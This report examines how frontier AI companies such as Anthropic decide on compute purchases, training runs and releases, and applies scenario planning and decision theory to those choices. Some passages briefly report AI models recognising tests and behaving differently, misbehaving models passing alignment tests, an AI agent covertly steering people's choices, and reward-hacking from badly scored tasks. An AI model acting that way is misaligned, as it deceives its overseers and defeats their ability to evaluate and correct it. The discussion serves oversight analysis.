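# How frontier AI companies decide strategy when capabilities change quickly

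## The decisions, the people who make them, and what outsiders can see

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Their models are very large neural networks that write text and computer code. Many also work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps without a person prompting each one.

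The leaders of a frontier AI company set its strategy mainly by deciding what to train, how much computing power (compute) to buy and for how many years, how to divide it between research, training and paying customers, when staff and the public may each use a new model, and what would make the company stop. Some of these are go/no-go decisions, meaning decisions to start, continue, release or stop something costly or hard to reverse. A few people make these decisions, mostly in private.

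### From compute contract to release

The first go/no-go decision on a new model is whether to sign a contract for machines that may not exist yet. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware's account of the prospectus the company filed before its November 2026 stock-market listing. The people who sign cannot know how capable the eventual model will be or how many customers will pay for it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that the contracts bind Anthropic for years, while its customers can leave at any time.

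Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use and $2.38 billion to serving customers. Researchers use part of the larger share for small experiments that help them judge which ideas deserve a full-size run.

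That run is pretraining, the long and costly first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Approving it is the second big go/no-go decision. The run ties up a great deal of hardware and produces weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) that a thief could copy. Security is therefore part of the decision to start. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic gave weight protection as one reason for moving its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027.

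In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining, developers give the model tasks and reward it for doing them well. They choose which tasks to include, how to score them, how long to train, and which checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) to build on. These choices are less visible than the start of pretraining, but they matter because a badly scored task teaches the model to earn a high score and neglect the task's purpose. Anthropic has been reworking its RL tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its makers' intentions, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

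The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before any public release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a study by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that by August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. The decision to deploy a model internally is easy to overlook because customers don't see it, but it lets the model start work on its successor. Anthropic held back the full internal deployment of one advanced model for extra testing and monitoring, a separate decision from the pretraining delay. It is also trying a 14-day wait between finishing a model's training and using that model to make the next generation more capable.

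Public release is the last and most familiar step. The company tests for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards, and chooses who gets access and at what price. It can withdraw the model later if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would also cover earlier steps. According to Mynavi News' summary, the law would require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using the model internally, and when it releases the model.

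Other consequential decisions have no fixed place in the sequence. Pistillo and colleagues list decisions to scale up experiments, weaken the oversight of agents, pause work because of a risk assessment, and retire or replace models. Staffing decisions also belong on the list. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

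### Who has the last word

A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, which can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Amodei runs Anthropic, but an independent trust can elect most of its directors, and its seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind and answers to Sundar Pichai at Alphabet, Google's parent, where Google's two founders hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its votes, so no one at Meta can overrule him. Elon Musk makes the final decisions at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk's hands.

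Formal power of this kind reveals little about who approves a particular training run. Pistillo and colleagues attribute go/no-go decisions to chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policy, and safety and security committees, but they describe the industry in general, not individual companies. More detail exists for Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, guides long-term research and oversees model development, while Amodei's sister Daniela runs operations, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust chooses directors but does not manage daily operations, according to Financial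 Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Executives therefore presumably make most go/no-go decisions unless the board steps in.

Humans still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, according to the public evidence that Pistillo and colleagues collected, but AI agents increasingly prepare the options. Anthropic has said that it may require human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. Human approval may also be a weaker check than it appears. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent was covertly favouring.

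### Clocks that run at different speeds

The decisions are harder because not everything moves at the same pace. Observer named Claude Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's latest model in November 2025, and by September 2026 the company had reached Opus 5.5. That makes five new versions (4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5) in about ten months, in one product line. People disliked 4.7, 4.8 and 5, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long review of the company's prospectus.

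A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which combines outside tests with the company's own data, reports that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

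Compute contracts run far longer. Those Anthropic had signed by the end of 2025 last from one to 20 years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays reporting by Fortune. The amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in total purchase and lease obligations, with $70.7 billion due within a year of the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

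It is harder for outsiders to learn how often boards meet. US rules require listed companies to report each year how often their directors met, but Anthropic went public only in November 2026 and OpenAI is still private. Large American companies commonly hold one regular board meeting a quarter and call others as needed.

| Clock | Figure in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New Claude Opus version | About every two months | Count from Observer, Mowshowitz and Tom's Hardware |
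| Doubling of the time horizon | About four months | Anthropic |
| Regular board meeting | About three months | Common US practice |
| Wait before a new model helps improve the next | 14 days, on trial at Anthropic | Mynavi News |
| Buying compute ahead of need | 12 to 18 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Length of a compute contract | One to 20 years | UA.News |

An annual plan fits none of these well. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With a four-month doubling time, a plan made in January for a model that handles 12-hour tasks would have to cover a model that handles 96-hour tasks by the next January, an increase from one and a half working days to twelve. Between two quarterly board meetings, the horizon grows by about two thirds and one or two new Opus versions appear.

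A one-year plan is too short for compute. A company mostly uses machines it ordered before the year began, and those it orders now will arrive after the plan has expired. Over an 18-month lead time, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months, but about 6-fold at the older rate of doubling every seven months. A buyer who does not know which trend will hold is therefore ordering for models whose task lengths could differ almost fourfold, and what customers will pay for those models is also uncertain. Past growth was uneven too. In Anthropic's own examples, its models went from four-minute tasks to 90-minute tasks between March 2024 and March 2025, a factor of more than 20, and then to 12-hour tasks in the following year, a factor of eight.

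It is less clear how binding the long contracts are than how long they run. Reuters reported that about 80% of an earlier total of at least $518 billion over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. But the investors' site inter.capital, a weaker source, describes a contract with SpaceX that runs to May 2029 and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. That exit clause is valuable to a company that cannot forecast its needs, though the supplier can use it too.

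### What nobody knows at the moment of decision

Executives see more than outsiders do, but they do not know how far their rivals have progressed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026), quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rival's latest product can be months behind its latest model. That delay can be about as long as the lead between companies, so a company considering a six-week pause cannot tell whether it would lose first place by waiting.

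Developers also don't know in advance what their own next model will be able to do. They can estimate how much a larger run will reduce a model's average prediction error, but they cannot tell from that which skills the model will gain. Anthropic describes most progress as a loop of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. At every release, the company gives the new model the same task of making the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. An executive who approved compute for Mythos Preview in 2025 could hardly have relied on such a gain when setting a budget.

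A clean result in pre-release testing is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a bridge or a drug, partly because models soon score near the top of capability tests. Scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons, could establish only that Mythos Preview handles tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its tasks can measure. Tests of intent are even less reliable. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary production models from ones that researchers had deliberately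 trained to misbehave.

Outsiders see even less. Companies disclose how they use AI in their own research voluntarily and sporadically, and each uses its own measures. Their model reports each cover a single model at its public release. In November 2026 METR published what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. But a planned check on how much compute Anthropic gives to safety was dropped midway through the project, and the published version left out most of the decisive evidence, so readers have to take much of the result on METR's word.

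### How each kind of evidence leans

A prospectus is the most dependable company document because investors can sue over false statements in it. That liability makes lawyers careful about what goes in, but it does much less to control emphasis. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries a warning that no regulator has vouched for the accuracy of the contents. Anthropic also blacked out the total of its compute commitments in the first public version, so for two weeks readers had only estimates, such as MarketWatch's $807 billion. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic used the document to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, so that it would sound like a normal company. That is one critic's reading, but the company had a clear incentive to do this. Charters and court records are reliable on a narrower range of questions. A charter establishes who may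 overrule whom, but not whether anyone ever has. Testimony is given under oath, but it covers only the matter in dispute.

A chief executive's essay both informs and persuades. Amodei uses his to announce real measures, defend Anthropic's strategy and ask for legislation that would bind its competitors. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. Quartz called an earlier Amodei essay a "positioning statement". The financial stakes are now more direct as well. On the day the second Pacing the Frontier essay drew wide coverage, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, while Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after investors noticed a passage about replacing outside software with Anthropic's own.

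Companies' internal measurements are closer to the work than outside tests are, but less independent, because the company chooses what to measure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also uses Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. A published safety framework, the document in which a company links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, records what the company intended at publication, but the company can later rewrite it.

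Leaked memos show how leaders talk when they don't expect outsiders to read them, but the leaker chooses which memos to release, and the leaders wrote them to influence staff. Accounts given in interviews are also shaped by hindsight. Theory, experiments, scenarios and forecasts are less influenced by company interests, but they provide less direct evidence about the companies. A model of decision-making is only as reliable as its assumptions, and results from experiments with students or ordinary firms may not apply to a lab whose product changes every two months. Scenarios reflect their writers' views of what is likely, and forecasters can share the same blind spots.

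WPXI, UA.News and Mynavi News all covered Anthropic's pretraining delay, but all three accounts go back to Amodei's essay, so they don't independently confirm the company's account. Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented in the industry because it had to publish a prospectus in 2026 and its leaders write a great deal. They may not be typical, however, and xAI and Google DeepMind disclose far less about who decides what.

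## Theory: choosing when the forecast is unreliable

Anyone who orders computing capacity 18 months ahead has to act on a forecast that may be badly wrong. Planners in defence, the oil industry and water management have worked on this problem for decades. Their methods help a company choose a plan that would still be acceptable if the forecast were wrong, and notice early if it is, though they do little to improve the forecast itself.

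### Scenario planning, step by step

Scenario planning means testing a strategy against several different, internally consistent futures instead of one forecast. *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), a guide from the risk-analysis company RANE, lists eight steps. Other guides list more or fewer, but the core of the method fits into six.

Planners begin by naming a decision that has options, a deadline and someone who must approve it, such as how much capacity to order this quarter for use in 18 months. "What will AI look like in 2030?" is too vague to plan around. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues advise planners to start from the "ghost scenario", the future that the current strategy takes for granted. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers, listed 15 shared assumptions and agreed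 with the management team on three or four to challenge. A frontier AI company's ghost scenario might be a future in which customers keep paying more for better models and no rival is more than a few months ahead.

The next step is to list the driving forces, the outside developments that could change the answer. *The Futures Toolkit*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, suggests working through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental forces. It recommends writing each one as a change with a direction, such as "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy". For a compute order, the list might include growth in paying customers, price cuts by rivals, more efficient models that need fewer chips per task, electricity shortages and new rules on training.

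The third step is to sort these forces by importance and uncertainty. Planners act now on forces that are important and predictable. They put forces that are important and uncertain, which the Toolkit calls critical uncertainties, into the scenarios. They monitor uncertain forces of little importance and set the rest aside. In the compute example, the arrival of machines already under contract is fairly predictable, while growth in demand is a critical uncertainty.

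Planners then build a few distinct futures. They often take two critical uncertainties, give each two extreme values and describe the four combinations. More variables soon produce too many combinations to manage. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, puts the limit for reasoning by hand at four to six variables. Hua and Belfield's variables for studying EU competition law give 486 combinations, and the 14 that Kilian and colleagues chose for AI risk give more than 15 million. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) started with 25 variables for its own AI scenarios, cut them to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which left 512 combinations. Its researchers threw out those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. A future in which demand grows 30-fold while chips sit idle everywhere, for example,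 would be discarded because it contradicts itself and is useless as a test.

The fifth step is to test each option in every future, which the Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-Testing* worksheet calls wind-tunnelling. Planners look for options that perform acceptably in every future and for the conditions in which a favourite option fails. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) describes a chemical producer, "Alchemy", that tested its Asia-Pacific supply-chain strategy in four scenarios and prioritised initiatives that could succeed in several of them.

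Last, the planners set triggers, which are observations chosen in advance that set off stated actions. An example is "If paid usage has not doubled by June, cancel the second half of the order." An instruction like "Watch demand closely" doesn't qualify because it doesn't specify what observation would lead to what action.

### How this differs from forecasting

A forecaster estimates what will happen or how likely it is, while a scenario planner asks what the company would do in each of several futures, without having to decide which one is coming. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, an account of his years running scenario planning at the oil company Shell, considered forecasts dangerous because they are usually fairly accurate. They work while conditions stay much the same, but fail at the large shifts that make a whole strategy obsolete. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent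 American forecasters was that the economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

The French government, the US military and RAND, an American research institute, began using scenarios in the 1950s, and Shell brought them into business in the 1970s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). Wack's group at Shell knew the work of Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known scenario writer. The group's first scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low growth, and Shell's managers could not use them.

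It helped to separate the uncertain from the predetermined, by which Wack meant events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream at Benares can know days ahead that the river will rise. Similarly, the chips that AI companies ordered last year will arrive, and someone will have to pay for them.

Scenario planning still requires some forecasting. Convergence Analysis points out that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but a real one usually works in some and fails in others. The company then has to forecast whether the scenarios where it works are more likely than those where it fails, which is a narrower question than before.

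Wack's team also used scenarios to measure regret. By 1973 the team was convinced that the oil market was heading for a break. It wrote two "phantom" scenarios, one in which the break came five years late, roughly the time Shell needed to bring a new facility into service, and one in which it came 15 years late, roughly the time Shell needed to pay the facility off. Managers could then see how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. A company can apply the same idea, using numbers, when ordering computing capacity.

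### How much computing power to buy

Suppose a company needs one unit of capacity today. In 18 months demand may have grown 3, 10 or 30 times, and its planners put the probabilities at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. It must order now, and the supplier offers 3, 10 or 30 units. Each unit costs 1 and earns 1.5 if customers use it, otherwise nothing. If the company buys *Q* units and customers want *D*, then

profit = 1.5 × min(*Q*, *D*) − *Q*.

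| Units bought | Profit if demand is 3 | Profit if demand is 10 | Profit if demand is 30 | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | −5.5 | 5 | 5 | 1.85 | 10 |
| 30 | −25.5 | −15 | 15 | −9.15 | 27 |

To find the expected value, the company multiplies each profit by its probability and adds the results. For 10 units that gives 0.3 × (−5.5) + 0.7 × 5 = 1.85, slightly more than the certain 1.5 from buying 3. Buying 30 loses 9.15 on average. A company that maximises expected value therefore buys 10.

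Under minimax regret, a company chooses the order whose largest possible regret is smallest, and it needs no probabilities to do so. Regret is the difference between what the company earned and what the best order would have earned, given the actual demand. If the company buys 10 units and demand is 3, its regret is 7, because it lost 5.5 when it could have made 1.5. Its regret is zero if demand is 10, and 10 if demand is 30. The company again orders 10 units under this rule.

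A more cautious company may follow maximin, choosing the option with the best worst case. Buying 3 units earns at least 1.5, while the other two orders could lose 5.5 and 25.5, so it buys 3. A company that would go bankrupt on any loss above 5 also buys 3, even if its leaders care only about expected value, because buying 10 carries a 30% chance of losing 5.5. The fixed order sizes partly explain this choice, since the company could otherwise buy 9.5 units and lose at most 5.

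The expected-value answer follows from the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to decide in the morning how many papers to stock. Take one extra unit of capacity. The company gains 0.5 if customers use it and loses 1 if they do not, so the unit is worth buying when the chance of use is at least two thirds. Customers will use units 4 to 10 with probability 0.7 and units 11 to 30 with probability 0.3, so the company should stop at 10. In general, with a cost *c* and revenue *r* per unit, it should order the smallest *Q* for which

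P(*D* ≤ *Q*) ≥ (*r* − *c*) / *r*.

The right-hand side here is one third. The probability that demand is at most 3 is 0.3, just under one third, and the probability that it is at most 10 is 0.7.

Ordering 10 units is only narrowly the best choice. If the planners raised the probability of the low case from 0.3 to 0.34, the best order would drop to 3. Ordering 30 units, enough for the highest case, is much harder to justify. An executive would have to believe either that the highest case has a probability of more than two thirds or that each unit will earn more than 3.33.

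A third justification may matter most for a frontier AI company. Unsold newspapers are worthless the next day, but researchers can use computing capacity that customers don't want. Suppose each unsold unit is worth 0.8 to the company's own research. The company then loses only 0.2 on each unsold unit, and the required chance of use falls from 67% to 29%. Buying 30 becomes the best choice, with an expected value of 3.73 against 3.53 for buying 10. The worst loss shrinks to 3.9, which even the fragile company could survive. The result depends heavily on the 0.8 estimate, because below about 0.79 the best order is 10 again. Executives who want a large order also have an incentive to overestimate the value of spare chips.

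Some analysts look for a robust choice instead of an optimal one. The University of Bologna's *Sustainable decision making in climate change adaptation* defines a robust strategy as one that performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes RAND's method for finding such strategies. Analysts use computers to test a strategy against a very large number of possible paths, then look for what the failures have in common. The aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions. The small example doesn't need a computer. Buying 10 units loses money if demand ends below 6.7, and it beats buying 3 only if demand ends above 7.7. Executives may find it easier to discuss whether demand will pass 7.7 than to agree on a set of probabilities.

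### When waiting pays

A release raises a different problem, because the company can often learn something by waiting. Suppose the company gains 10 from launching a safe model and loses 100 from launching an unsafe one, and there is a 5% chance that the model is unsafe. Launching at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the company should launch if it has no way to find out more.

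Now suppose it can run a test that catches 80% of unsafe models and never stops a safe one. It launches only if the model passes. Safe models still contribute 9.5, but an unsafe one gets through only 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2), so the expected loss falls from 5 to 1. The expected value with the test is 8.5, and the improvement is

0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4.

Waiting for the result is therefore worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than 4. This limit is the chance that the model is dangerous, times the chance that the test catches it, times the loss avoided. A weaker test justifies less delay. If models recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 40% of unsafe ones, the limit falls to 2. If the test still catches 80% but also stops a tenth of safe models, the limit is about 3.

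A test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. If the chance of an unsafe model were above one third, even a clean result from this test would not justify a launch, so the test would have no value. The test is worth most, about 7.3, when that chance is one in eleven, the point at which launching untested would just break even.

A close rival raises the expected cost of waiting. Suppose a delay always costs 1 in lost sales, and another 5 if a rival launches in the meantime. If the probability of a rival launch is *q*, the expected cost is 1 + 5*q*, and waiting is worthwhile as long as *q* is below 60%. If coming second costs 10 instead of 5, *q* must be below 30%. If rivals are as close as Amodei estimates, *q* could be high for a delay of several months, but it should usually be much lower for a two-week test.

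The rival has to make the same calculation, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If both expect the other to wait, waiting lowers a company's payoff by only 1, so both run the test and can expect 7.5 each. If both expect the other to launch, waiting lowers it by 6, so both launch untested and can expect 4.5 each. A credible promise to wait could be enough to make both better off. But a company that launches alone may also win customers it would otherwise have had to share. If those customers are worth more than 3, launching is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to wait. Both companies then launch and can expect 4.5 each, and only an enforceable rule would get them to 7.5.

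These sums include only the company's own losses. If an unsafe launch also caused outsiders losses of 900, the test would be worth 40 to society but only 4 to the company. An executive who correctly weighed the company's interests could therefore launch far too soon for everyone else.

A large, visible commitment made early may also persuade a rival to hold back, an advantage the example leaves out. Smit and Moraitis combine scenarios with game theory and the valuation of flexible investments in a method they call option games. Chermack and colleagues summarise it as a way to compare waiting and investing in stages with moving early to pre-empt competitors. Smit and Moraitis apply it to an airport expansion and to a mining company's acquisitions. A buyer of compute faces a similar trade-off, though AI models go out of date faster than airports are built.

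### Plans built on triggers

In an adaptive plan, the company commits to a first step and decides in advance what it will watch for and how it will respond. Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend combining "no regret" moves, which make sense in every scenario, with smaller, flexible investments that the company can expand or abandon later. The handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* presents two formal methods for making adaptive plans, Dynamic Adaptive Planning and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways.

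In the compute example, the first three units are the no-regret move because they earn 1.5 in every future, while the return on the other seven is uncertain. Suppose the supplier lets the company order 10 units and, for a fee, return seven within six months. Returning them saves 7 when demand is low, so the right to return them is worth 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 to a company that would have ordered 10 anyway. It is worth 2.45 to the company that cannot survive a loss above 5, because that company can order 10 units instead of 3. The exit clause reported in Anthropic's SpaceX contract is a right of this kind.

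The right to hand capacity back is of little use unless the company knows when to use it. If demand grew steadily, after six months it would be about 1.4 times today's level on the way to 3-fold growth, 2.2 times on the way to 10-fold and 3.1 times on the way to 30-fold. Keeping the seven units pays only if demand eventually passes 7.7 times today's level, which would mean roughly doubling in the first six months. The company can therefore decide in advance to hand back the seven units if demand has not doubled by then. It also needs to name someone to check the figure and set a date for the check before the right expires.

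Real demand is uneven, so the trigger will sometimes be wrong. Handing the units back by mistake costs 3.5 in lost profit, while keeping them by mistake costs 7. The company should therefore accept some false alarms and give up the units once it thinks the probability of the low case is above one-third, which is again the newsvendor ratio.

Companies can also set triggers for danger, as they do in their safety frameworks. Leaders decide what they would do while the question is still hypothetical, before a finished model and a waiting sales team make one option much more attractive than the other.

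### Objections

Planners can only test a strategy against futures they have thought of. Schoemaker and Phadnis note that neither Shell, despite its experience, nor the Pentagon anticipated the fall of the Berlin Wall. Planners also leave out some futures on purpose. CFG's researchers discarded every combination in which the US and China escalate their AI rivalry before AI can greatly speed up AI research, because they thought governments would not yet care enough. They may be right, but their scenarios don't help a reader plan for the possibility that they are wrong.

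The choice of which futures to consider can decide how much compute to buy. Suppose someone adds a fourth future to the compute example, in which demand grows 100-fold, and the supplier also offers 100 units. The maximum regret from buying 10 units rises to 45, and buying 30 now has the smallest maximum regret, at 35. The minimax regret choice therefore changes from 10 units to 30, even if the added future is extremely unlikely, because the rule ignores probability. Maximin is just as sensitive to adding a future with low demand. If demand might not grow at all, buying 3 units no longer guarantees a profit and could lose 1.5.

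Defenders point out that a set of scenarios omits far fewer futures than a forecast does, but a company may still meet a future that nobody wrote down. More practically, Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend paying particular attention to signals that fit none of the scenarios, because they suggest that the set needs revising. A company can also keep reserves that are useful whatever happens, such as cash and contracts it can leave. This seems to me the better reply, though reserves cost money and a rival may do without them.

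Another objection is that the probabilities are invented. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate the chance that demand for AI will grow 30-fold, so "0.3" may be little more than a hunch. Some planners respond by leaving probabilities out. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it, and Ramirez and colleagues hold that a good scenario is plausible, not probable. But the company still has to place an order. If it buys 10 units to maximise its expected profit, it is acting as if the low case had a chance of at most one third, even if nobody has stated a probability.

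A better response is to work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. For the compute order, a shift from 0.3 to 0.34 is enough. The decision to wait for the safety test can withstand a much larger error. If the loss from waiting is 1, and launching untested would otherwise be worthwhile, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of an unsafe model is above 1.25%. Someone who put that chance at 5% could be almost four times too high and still be right to wait. Leaders can therefore spend their time on the arguments about probability that could change a decision and leave the others unsettled.

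The third objection is that people notice triggers too late. Schoemaker and Phadnis recount that a submarine captain near Pearl Harbor heard explosions on 7 December 1941 and assumed that workers were blasting a new road. People may also half-knowingly ignore signs they do not want to see. A numerical threshold set in advance makes people less likely to misread or ignore a sign, provided that somebody checks it often enough. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, had 15 experts review its warning signals once a quarter. At a frontier AI company, a quarterly review would have the same weakness as a quarterly board meeting, because capabilities can change too much in between.

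Scenarios also go out of date. RANE says a full project takes three or four months, and CFG's took eight. CFG's researchers acknowledge that one or two months of AI progress can substantially change the expected path. Ramirez and colleagues report that Fazer produced a set of scenarios within two months by focusing on a few assumptions and using AI to help with research and drafting. A new model can come out even in that time, so a company would do better to keep revising one set than to start again each year.

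Planners can allow for delay by setting the trigger below the level they actually fear. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, needs a month to confirm a result and takes two more to put safeguards in place. In the worst case six months pass between the moment a model crosses the line and the moment the safeguards work. If capability doubles every *d* months and the total delay is *L* months, the trigger should be at

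danger level ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*).

With a four-month doubling time and a six-month delay, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of about 2.8 during the delay. A company worried about models that can work alone on 100-hour tasks should therefore act when they reach about 35 hours. If the doubling time shortened to three months, it would have to act at 25 hours. This margin protects against steady growth, but a single new model can pass both the trigger and the danger level at once. To guard against such a jump, the company needs its safeguards ready before training ends, and it will sometimes pay for safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

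## Experiments and company studies: scenario planning, speed and powerful chief executives

Triggers and safety margins are useful only if executives act on them. Researchers have studied how students, transport officials and the managers of small computer firms make such decisions. None of this work involved a frontier AI company, so its relevance depends on whom the researchers studied and what they counted as a good decision.

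### Scenario planning

By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of America's largest companies, reported using scenario planning. More than 30 years later, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues could find only three experiments on whether it influences managers' judgement, all of them with students (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). They also cite a field study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but this may be because stronger companies are more likely to use it.

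Two of the three experiments measured confidence. Most people are too sure of their forecasts. When managers give a range for next year's profit margin and say they are 90% certain of it, the true figure falls outside the range much more often than one time in ten. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) found that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margin and market share after working with scenarios. Schoemaker argues that scenarios offset overconfidence through another error, the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a single event within it, although the story cannot come true unless the event happens. A detailed scenario may therefore help them take an unfamiliar future seriously and so make them less certain about the familiar one.

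Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996. Psychology undergraduates who had used scenarios were more confident than a control group in their forecasts of matters such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group and his students knew more about what they were forecasting. Neither result shows whether scenarios made the forecasts more accurate. A wider range is an improvement only if it contains the truth more often, and Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts ran for five decades, too long for the study to check them in full.

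The third experiment tested framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented differently, for instance as jobs saved instead of jobs lost. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found less of this bias among 252 graduate management students who used scenarios. Decision quality also improved more than with traditional planning tools, but the students rated their own decisions, so a method that merely felt more thorough could have scored higher.

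Phadnis and colleagues then tried the method on professional planners in one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Officials and industry executives judged investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert filled in a questionnaire beforehand and spent the morning in a group that worked through a single scenario. The groups then compared their conclusions. In the first two workshops, the experts filled in the questionnaire again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

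By the end of the first workshop, the experts had changed the recommendation or their confidence in it for 55% of their 343 judgements. By the end of the second, they had done so for about 70% of 285. Their average confidence barely changed in the second workshop, from 81.1% to 81.4%, so that workshop replicated neither of the earlier results on confidence. There was again no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. People who answer the same questions twice within a week will change some answers anyway, particularly on the seven-point scale used in the second workshop, so nobody knows how many of the changes came from the scenarios.

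The direction of the changes is more informative. When experts in the second workshop changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their assigned scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour; when the investment was wasteful, 69% were against it. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so differences between the experts are unlikely to explain this. But the same experts had voted an hour earlier on which investments were useful or wasteful, so the result may partly reflect their wish to be consistent.

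Whoever chooses the scenarios may be able to influence the decision. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that managers at the delivery company UPS decided to invest in retail locations after considering a scenario called "Brave New World", in which markets were deregulated and global. Writers on scenario planning tell this as a success story, but it also suggests how the chief executive of an AI company could win approval for a huge compute order by having the board study only a scenario in which a rival is about to overtake the company. The defence is to require the board to study several scenarios, including one that the chief executive would prefer to leave out.

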